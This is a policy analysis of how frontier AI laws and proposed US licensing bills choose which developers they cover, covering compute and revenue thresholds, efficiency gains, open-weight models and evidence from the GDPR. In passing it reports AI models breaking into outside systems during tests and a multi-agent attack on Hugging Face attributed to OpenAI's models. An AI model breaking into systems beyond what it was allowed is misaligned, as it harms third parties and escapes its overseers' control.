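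Neither state's general laws have a compute or revenue threshold, so an attorney general could use them against the insurance-claims firm, or to punish a mid-sized laboratory that SB 53's penalties don't reach. But both of these suits target OpenAI, one of the best-known AI companies in the world. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that California seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other large developers' models also broke into outside systems during tests, but the complaint describes an attack that involved hundreds of agents and lasted two and a half days. The scale of the incident may therefore explain the choice of defendant as well as OpenAI's fame does. No small developer is known to have caused anything comparable,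 so it is impossible to tell whether California would have treated one differently.

### How many developers are covered?

KPMG estimates that "only a few companies and models" may currently meet the revenue and compute thresholds, but that the number could rise rapidly by 2030. By comparison, the AI Office sent its August letters to more than 30 companies, under a law whose lower compute threshold is a thousand times smaller.

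Counts can differ depending on what people include. A count of developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model includes laboratories without revenue, while a count of large frontier developers excludes them. A count of models will be higher than either if companies each train several. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon far exceed the revenue threshold, so their status depends on training compute, which companies seldom publish. Outsiders have to estimate it, and their estimates can differ on whether a company exceeds the compute threshold.

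The laws' definitions of covered developers may also change. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature, while New York's office can make rules itself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still faces in implementing SB 53. New York must publish the names of the large developers that register. This will be the first official list, but it will omit any company that wrongly believes it is below the threshold.

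## Whom would a requirement of government approval before release bind?

New York's register will soon show which large developers operate there, but it doesn't let officials block a model. Hashim and colleagues report that three proposals in the US Congress would each set up tests for advanced models and let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous ones.

The idea of requiring government approval before release predates the incidents of 2026. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have made developers above a compute threshold submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market.

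### How the three proposals differ

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Condition for release | Government approval | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government safety standards, with a power to block |
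| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

Only the MONITOR Act would make approval the normal condition of release. Schiff introduced it on December 3, and the start of the announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The bill therefore probably wouldn't target the invented insurance-claims firm. Whether it would bind the invented laboratory and the foreign open-weight developer depends on its trigger. Both would need approval if the trigger were 10^26 operations alone, but neither would if the bill copied the states' revenue test.

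Schiff (2026) also argued for wide coverage in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, which praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and called for Congress to make them "a requirement of all companies". Taken literally, that would include a two-person start-up, though the essay is about frontier AI.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in regulating what companies do internally. Government evaluators would test models before both internal use and release, so a developer couldn't avoid the tests by keeping a powerful model to itself, as it can under the Chinese rules. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but give no amounts or thresholds.

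SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This is a serious threat to a company with $20 billion in revenue but much less of one to a company with few assets, for the reason Shavell gives. It could also create uncertainty for open-weight developers, because if a stranger downloaded a model, removed its safeguards and lost control of it, a court would have to decide whether the original developer was still responsible.

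Another part of SAFE could keep newcomers from catching up with incumbents, which its sponsors may not intend. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could under SAFE make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities, or the inputs to development, grow. Suppose CAISI let every company double its training compute once a year. The invented incumbent could go from 3 × 10^26 operations to 6 × 10^26, and the laboratory from 2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26. The laboratory would remain at two thirds of the incumbent's compute for as long as both used their full allowance. CAISI could avoid this by setting looser limits for companies that are behind.

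Most of SAFE would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem.

### The spending test in the FRONTIER Act

The first version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public definitions. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23, seven weeks after releasing a longer draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan published a summary of the revised bill in November, with full text to follow (Targeted News Service), so the numbers below may have changed.

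The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws, but it sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. A "large" frontier developer has had both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over the previous three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Both tests include affiliates. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

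Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. Very large developers would also need an assessment by an independent verification organisation. The government would license these organisations, not the models. An organisation would have good reason to be strict, because it could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

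The July bill would reach a fast-growing laboratory much sooner than California's law, because it tests size on the first day of each month. The hypothetical laboratory that begins selling access in February 2027 would count as large under California's law only in January 2028. Under the July bill, it would count as large on March 1, 2027, if it had already spent $1 billion and earned about $180 million a month. It would then have 90 days to publish its framework, if the bill's first-year grace period had already ended.

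But the laboratory would be in the lowest tier before its first sales, however much it spent. The spending test also excludes a developer that trains a frontier model cheaply. Supporters see this kind of test as protection for small companies. One says in a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to large research investments lets smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape".

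The regulator could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to act if a cheaper model turned out to be dangerous. The regulator would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The July definitions would give open-weight developers no general exemption. The definition of "deploy" includes giving others a copy of a model to modify. One of the bill's examples of a "substantial modification" is releasing the weights of an existing model, if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that first sold access and later offered a free download might therefore have to assess and disclose the risks twice. That seems reasonable, because the company can't take the weights back. The duty to protect weights from theft covers only nonpublic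 weights, so it wouldn't stop anyone from publishing theirs.

The insurance-claims firm would be outside all three tiers because the bill, like the state laws, defines a frontier developer by the training a company does itself.

### Testers and queues

An approval rule can bind only as many developers as testers have time to evaluate. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a blueprint for federal legislation, argues that a rule requiring testing before release has little force if CAISI can't keep up with every frontier release. The institute counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, at that scale, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers.

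The number of covered companies therefore affects which bill is practical. Placing ten evaluators inside each of five companies would take 50 people. If a lower threshold brought in 30 companies, about as many as the EU's AI Office wrote to in August, SAFE would need 300 evaluators, more than twice the AI Office's entire staff.

Under licensing, a shortage of testers also creates a queue. If five companies each submitted six models a year and the testers could handle 24, six models would be waiting after a year, enough to occupy the testers for three months. A first-come, first-served queue would treat everyone equally in law, but it would hurt a newcomer more than an incumbent, as the three-month review did in the invented example.

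Who pays for the tests matters for the same reason. If MONITOR let its verification organisations charge a flat $3 million per model, the incumbent would pay 0.015% of its annual revenue and the open-weight developer nearly 4%. Taxpayers would presumably pay the evaluators under SAFE, unless Congress added a fee.

Even a well-staffed regulator would struggle to make a foreign open-weight developer wait for approval before releasing a model. It could more easily order American companies that host the weights to take them down, which would make the model harder to find and might stop American businesses from using it.

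### What happens before release now

Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Officially, federal reviews of new frontier models are voluntary under the June executive order, as Roll Call reported.

The administration seems to be restricting releases more than the order requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI legislation, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The clearest public case is the export controls that made two Anthropic models unavailable in June. That case alone could make other companies wait when officials ask. A developer with billions in revenue has a lot to lose from export controls, so by Becker's formula even a small chance of them would outweigh the cost of a few weeks' delay.

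According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), administration officials had dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI until April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities.

The companies known to take part in voluntary safety measures are large. On September 29, leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with President Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg stood with the president at the press briefing afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic had also pledged to slow development, and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. In the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

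Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups warned Senate leaders that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". This limits coverage as well as strictness, because an accord can't bind a developer that wasn't invited or declined to sign.

In October the White House unveiled its Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers. By early December it had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

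The deadline is for hiring an auditor, not for passing an audit or getting permission, so on its own it doesn't amount to a licence. Its reach depends on who counts as a frontier developer. The invented laboratory would count under the state laws' compute test but not under a list of the best-known companies. Congress has passed no law requiring these auditors, so the task force probably couldn't fine a company for missing the date, though the administration could pressure the company in other ways.

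The pressure works best on closed developers with large American businesses. Export controls, for example, can make such a developer cut off foreign users. US export rules have generally not covered software that anyone can freely download, so this threat is much weaker against a developer that has already published its weights. The administration may not notice a small firm at all. The current practice therefore seems to bind a few large incumbents tightly and almost nobody else, but nobody can confirm that until the criteria are public.

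### India's two-week permission rule

India tried something similar in March 2024 and dropped it almost at once. On March 1 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory asking online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to label the models' output as possibly wrong. The ministry asked platforms to report on their compliance within 15 days.

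The advisory set no threshold for size, users or compute, and it didn't explain how much testing was enough. Every chatbot sometimes gives false answers, so a cautious lawyer could have concluded that all of them needed permission. Founders and investors objected that start-ups couldn't work this way.

On March 4 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister at the ministry, wrote on social media that only large platforms would need permission and start-ups would not. This greatly narrowed the rule, but the exemption existed only in his post. Start-ups couldn't tell from the post how large they could grow before they needed permission, or whether they were exempt if they supplied a model to a large platform. On March 15 the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped the permission requirement but still required labels.

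The episode was too short to show how officials would have treated small and large companies, but it shows that an exemption for small firms needs to be in the rule from the start. The American practice has a similar weakness, since a small developer that isn't part of the talks has to guess whether the government expects to hear from it.

### Speech and due process

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes courts suspicious of prior restraints, such as rules that require official permission before someone may speak or publish. Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. The closest precedents concern computer code, and they help open-weight developers more than closed ones.

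In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a mathematician wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but the government treated publication as an export that needed a licence. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech.

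An open-weight developer could argue that publishing weights is like publishing code. The government would answer that programmers read source code to learn from it, while nobody reads billions of parameters, which mostly make a machine run. It could cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A licence requirement aimed at preventing help with biological weapons might survive on similar grounds. The government's practical case is also strongest for open weights, because a review after release comes too late.

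A closed developer sells a service and keeps its weights secret, so it is less like a publisher. The developer could argue instead that the model's answers are the developer's own speech or its users' speech.

If the courts did treat release as speech, the details of a licence would matter a great deal to small developers. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a short, fixed time and to go to court to defend a ban, and it required a prompt ruling from the judge. The Court later excused permit schemes that don't depend on content from most of these safeguards, but officials still need clear standards. Courts could treat a review of AI models as depending on content or not, since it would judge a model partly by what it can tell people.

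Small developers would gain most from firm deadlines and clear standards, because they can least afford to wait or to sue. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), the Supreme Court let a newspaper that hadn't applied for a permit challenge a mayor's broad discretion over permits for newspaper boxes. A start-up might likewise be able to challenge vague AI licensing standards without first paying to apply.

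The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process applies whether or not a model is speech. The government must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before it takes away something valuable, but in an emergency it can act first and hold a hearing soon after. SAFE's emergency powers would probably rely on this exception. If the hypothetical laboratory spent $150 million a month, a 60-day halt would cost it $300 million, so it might fail even if it won the hearing. Due process also requires laws to be clear enough for people to know what they forbid. A threshold of 10^26 operations meets that standard more easily than a power to decide case by case which models are "advanced".

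Foreign developers are in a weaker position. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the open-weight developer probably couldn't bring a speech claim itself. But Americans have a right to receive publications from abroad, which the Court recognised in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) when it struck down restrictions on the delivery of foreign communist propaganda. An American website that hosted the weights, or a company that used them, would be a better plaintiff.

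### What Congress could still change

None of these proposals has passed either chamber, and any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills with different thresholds. Beyer was still asking experts for comments on SAFE's text in November. Obernolte, who led the July version of FRONTIER with Trahan, is not formally a sponsor of the revised one. Of the three proposals, only SAFE has a Republican sponsor.

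A different bill could also overtake them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft from Senate negotiators that would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, but also override state AI laws. The longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, and Bullock thought the damage from this outweighed the draft's benefits. The three current proposals leave stronger state laws in place.

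Whether Congress overrides state law could matter as much to a mid-sized laboratory as the federal threshold. If Congress licensed only the very largest developers and left state law alone, the laboratory would still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress kept the same narrow licence but overrode state law, the laboratory could release a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations without having to meet any federal or state requirements.

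## What do compute and revenue thresholds catch and miss as training gets cheaper?

Most of the American laws and bills start with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU's stricter duties start at 10^25. Legislators settled on these numbers between 2023 and 2025. Developers have since built much bigger data centres, which pushes more models over a fixed threshold. They have also found ways to train capable models with fewer operations, so those models can stay under it.

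### Why lawmakers count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the best first filter for regulators. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training starts, so it knows early whether a law will cover it, and regulators can learn about the model before anyone uses it. User numbers and safety test results come much later.

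Outsiders can also check the compute figure. An Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers used in 2023, can carry out about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A cloud company that rented 10,000 of them to a customer for 13 weeks would know that the customer had used at most 2.5 × 10^25 operations, without seeing the model or the data. The check is harder when a developer owns its data centres.

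Compute also roughly tracks spending, so a compute threshold can exempt small firms without regulators having to examine their accounts. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, put the cost of training Falcon, one of the most capable open models of that year, at under $1 million. Its developer used 384 A100s for 60 days, or at most 6 × 10^23 operations. A run of 10^26 operations would have needed at least 160 times as many chip-hours and, at the same prices, cost well over $100 million.

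Heim and Koessler don't think compute alone can show which precautions a model needs, since some high-compute models are harmless and some low-compute models are dangerous. They would use a compute threshold to trigger notification and testing, then choose precautions based on the test results.

Regulators still have to decide which operations count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to its compute. Under the EU's text, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data also count. The choice mattered little in 2024, but developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations in the main run and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would exceed a 10^26 threshold under the EU's method but not under Heim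 and Koessler's.

Compute fits the criteria California has set for its definitions. Under Section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code, the Department of Technology must consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

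### More models above the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They started with the amount of compute that will be used for AI worldwide. One analysis suggested this would grow 3.4-fold a year, and past training data suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, for an average of about 4.1.

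They then assumed that developers would spend 40% of this total on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. To divide that compute among models of different sizes, they used data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023, in which a tenfold increase in size came with 8 to 13 times as much of the year's compute. They also varied the share taken by the year's largest run, since a larger run leaves less compute for others.

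| Threshold | Released models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The April 2025 counts come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. On the median forecast, an average of about 21 models a year would cross the higher threshold. The yearly number would rise over time, so the hypothetical testers in the licensing example, who could handle 24 models a year, would probably fall behind by 2028.

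These are counts of models, and the number of companies is much smaller. The forecast also includes models that their developers offer only in China, which neither the EU nor the US would regulate. It leaves out many obscure models, because Epoch AI's database only includes models that are notable in some way, such as having a million monthly users or costing over $1 million to train. So if past trends hold, the figure for 10^25 is more likely to be too low than too high.

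Kumar and Manning found that a moving threshold would keep the workload steadier. In their median forecast, a law covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold also starts to reach poorer developers. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations costs $130 million and the price falls by a third each year. After four years the run costs about $26 million, which a company with $80 million in revenue could perhaps afford. Heim and Koessler give this as a reason to raise thresholds over time. A revenue test also spares poorer developers, since California would give that company only the light duties of the middle tier. But it would spare the company however capable its model had become, and by then $26 million may buy a much better model than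 $130 million did.

### Capable models below the line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by the company's chief science officer. Many of the models used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. The post adds that the totals include reinforcement learning and other later training, so a stricter count would not put the models above 10^26.

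Anthropic did not say which models these were. Vladimir Nesov, an outsider who estimates training compute, replied to backslashN that he thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 operations and that several versions of the mid-sized Opus used less.

In California, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model with more than 10^26 operations, but according to National Law Review, a transparency report is due only for each new or substantially modified frontier model. Suppose an incumbent releases six models in a year, one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and five with between 3 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25. The law would require a transparency report only for the model above the threshold, even though the other five could account for most of the company's users and usage.

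A company that never crosses the compute threshold has no duties. A rival with $20 billion in revenue whose best model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train isn't a frontier developer, so the revenue test never applies to it. But a less efficient company that uses 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train a weaker model has to file. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warned that a static threshold would produce this pattern. In the EU, all eight of these models would be subject to the stricter duties.

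Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, the lower threshold would roughly double the number of models above it by the end of 2028, though the revenue test would still limit the heavier duties to a few companies.

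McCandlish also blamed reliance on the compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack outside regulation, but that may be only part of the explanation. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the attack to fall short of SB 53's reporting threshold, and most incidents reportable under the law involve death, injury or loss of property. A lower compute threshold would not have helped if the attack did too little harm to be reportable. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, had the same compute threshold of 10^26, so it would also have missed the attack if compute was the obstacle.

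The disclosure is a problem for anyone trying to enforce a threshold using outside estimates. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but later considered a figure four times lower, which would put them below the line instead of above it. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, quotes another researcher's speculation that the model took about 10^27 operations. Companies usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons. Epoch AI's counts rely partly on such estimates, so fewer closed models may be above each line than the published figures suggest.

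### The arithmetic of efficiency

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates how fast training is becoming more efficient. Its researchers put many different tests on one scale of capability, and then separated the gains that came from more compute from the gains that came from better methods. They found that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, then after t years it takes

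10^26 / 6^t

which is about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. It passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. A new model with that capability would then avoid the stricter duties in the EU as well as everything in California, unless the Commission designated it individually.

The result depends heavily on the rate, and estimates of the rate differ widely:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until a tenth is enough |
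| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 times (doubling every 16 months) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 53 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Reason Foundation uses the slowest rate, which matches the trend in image recognition between 2012 and 2019. Kapoor and Narayanan note that training a classifier of the same quality became 44 times cheaper over that period. This rate is probably much too slow for language models. The threefold rate comes from an earlier study of language models up to 2023, which looked only at the main training run.

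The two fastest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a study of models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, the study fits a line over time through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average, but individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold. A critic took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable and added that newer models may be better prepared for the tests, but agreed that threefold is too low for this kind of progress. The study's overall guess for the next year is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

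### Why the extrapolation may mislead

The study measures catching up, which is easier than reaching a new capability first. A developer matching an existing model knows that it can be done, may know roughly how, and can train on that model's answers. Rates of 16 or 60 are therefore a better guide to how quickly a dangerous capability will spread than to how cheaply someone will create the next one.

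Past averages also hide big single improvements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes much of the gain to a few changes, including the switch to the transformer design in 2017 and 2018 and a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training text. The yearly gain will shrink if developers find no more changes like these. If AI systems start finding them, the gain could grow, and McCandlish expects progress to speed up for that reason.

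Some improvements also work much better in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new design saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A small laboratory therefore can't assume that a method that saved a large company six-sevenths of its compute will save as much in its own run. The laboratory may not learn the method at all, because companies keep their best ones secret.

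The compute used in the largest training runs is also growing, by about four times a year according to Heim and Koessler. If training became six times as efficient over the same year, the best new model would be as capable as one trained with the previous year's methods on 24 times the compute of that year's largest run. Its developer might well stay above the 10^26 threshold, even as models that match the previous year's best fall below it.

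### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the clearest example of how a threshold can fail, because each of its weaknesses is harder to fix once the weights are public. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, three months of progress cuts the compute needed by about a third. A developer that matched a closed model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations three months later would need only about 8 × 10^25, so California's law would cover the closed model but not its open-weight equivalent.

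DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from September 2025, is an example of how little compute a strong model may need. It scored in the highest band that the catch-up study tracked, yet Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^24 operations. That is a 26th of the American threshold and well under half of the EU's higher one. In the EU, its developer would therefore have only the basic duties, and the open-source exemption would reduce those further.

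Fine-tuning widens the gap between a model's training compute and its capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. A model trained with 10^25 operations could therefore perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, with perhaps 1% more compute. Anyone who downloads the weights can do this work. Changes that use so little compute fall far below the EU's one-third test for modified models, though the Commission may still consider the change in capability.

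Distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer trains a student model with 2 × 10^25 operations on a trillion tokens written by a teacher that took 3 × 10^26. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter in use, so a teacher with 500 billion of them needs

2 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 10^24 operations

to write the text. The EU's way of counting includes this, but it raises the student's total by only 5%. If regulators also counted the teacher's training, the total would be 3.2 × 10^26. New York's final law dropped the rule that addressed this problem.

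Many of the strongest open-weight developers are in China, where American and European officials can't inspect data centres or ask cloud companies how many chips a customer rented. They have to rely on what the developer publishes or on outside estimates, which for Opus were off by enough to cross the threshold. They would also struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no local assets.

An authority also can't undo the release. The weights are ordinary files, and even Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fit on one large hard drive, taking up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A copy runs without a connection to its developer, so the developer can't switch it off, install a safer version or see what someone uses it for. If a court orders one website to remove the files, people who already have them can put them on another.

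However, running a model of that size at a useful speed takes a rack of expensive chips, so most users will rent access from a hosting company, which officials can find and regulate. This gives authorities some control over the biggest open-weight models, but much less over a small distilled model that runs on a good desktop computer.

### Can licensing hold once training is cheap?

Kapoor and Narayanan concluded in 2023, when several companies and researchers were calling for licences, that a licensing regime could not last. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the rule, so the government would have to monitor the data centres where training takes place. As training got cheaper, more data centres would be able to produce a dangerous model, and the surveillance would have to cover all of them, in every country. Requiring licences only for the largest training runs would make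 the task easier at first, but they thought it would delay the problem by "a few years" at most.

Suppose a government can police a capability while it costs $100 million to train, but loses control once the cost falls to $1 million. Based on the estimates of efficiency gains, that fall would take roughly 4.2 years if efficiency improves threefold each year, 2.6 years if sixfold and 1.7 years if sixteenfold. Cheaper chips would shorten all three periods.

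GPT-4 prompted much of the 2023 debate. In the catch-up study, the compute needed to reach its approximate level fell about 8.6-fold a year from March 2023 to July 2025, or roughly 150-fold in all. Licensing models of that level would now mean licensing a very large number of developers, as Kapoor and Narayanan predicted.

Defenders of licensing can answer that GPT-4's abilities no longer need to be controlled. People have had years to learn what such models can do and to adapt, and the dangers that worry governments come from the newest models. On this view, a licence only has to delay each new capability long enough for testing and preparation, and the authority can then stop controlling it. Heim and Koessler's advice that regulators should raise a threshold when the models above it turn out to pose little risk fits this approach. So does Kumar and Manning's moving threshold, which covers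 a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

Whether a delay is enough depends on the danger. It may be enough for hacking. If a new model can find flaws in common software, its developer can give software companies early access so they can repair many of the flaws before others catch up. But a lag of three months would leave hospitals and small businesses little time to install the repairs. A delay helps less with biological weapons, because no update protects people from a new pathogen. A capability that is dangerous in the hands of a few people in 2027 will probably still be dangerous in 2030, when far more people can afford to train a model that has it. By then, a threshold that rose with the largest training runs would no longer cover such a model.

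The reply to Kapoor and Narayanan also depends on the assumption that the newest capabilities still require a training run large enough to notice. backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure undermines this assumption, and with it many plans for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough, if they aren't already. Nesov is less worried because, if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26.

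Distillation partly supports Nesov's position. If a cheap model can reach a new capability only by learning from an expensive one, an authority that controls the expensive model's release also controls when the cheap one becomes possible. Officials could use the delay before release only if the expensive model's developer had asked for permission and nobody stole the model or copied its answers during the review.

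## What happened to small firms and competition under other licensing and compliance regimes?

No one has yet run a licensing regime for AI training, so its effect on small developers can only be predicted. But economists have measured the effects of comparable rules in other industries, mostly by counting the firms or products that entered, left or lost customers. Small firms lost ground in several of these cases, but in others they did better than the theory of fixed costs would suggest. For example, medium-sized American firms seem to bear heavier compliance costs than small ones, and French labour law left small firms better off.

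### Websites and their suppliers after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It covers companies of any size, including foreign ones that serve people in the EU, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue. Companies don't need permission to operate, so the GDPR is closer to the EU AI Act's duties for model providers than to a licence.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside suppliers that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading sites during 2018, appearing as a French user, and used software to record which suppliers the browser contacted when it loaded a page. The average site used 14.5 suppliers before the GDPR took effect and 12.5 a week after. Three quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline.

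The largest suppliers lost the fewest customers. Johnson and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. Four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one grows to 40% and the others shrink to 20% each, the index rises to 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. For web suppliers, a firm's share was its fraction of all the links between sites and suppliers. In the first week after the GDPR took effect, the index rose 17%, from 146 to 171, and in advertising it rose 25%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Excluding Google and Facebook, concentration fell by about 6%.

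The rise was similar at sites with and without a tool for asking visitors' consent, so it probably came from the sites' own choices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites may have expected large suppliers to offer a better product or comply more reliably. Customers could react to an AI law in the same way. A hospital might choose Google's model over a start-up's because it assumes Google's paperwork is in order, even if the start-up has complied fully.

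Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of 2018. Sites were using as many suppliers as before, and overall concentration was only 0.6% above its old level. Advertising, the category that regulators had criticised most, was still 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have decided that small suppliers posed little risk.

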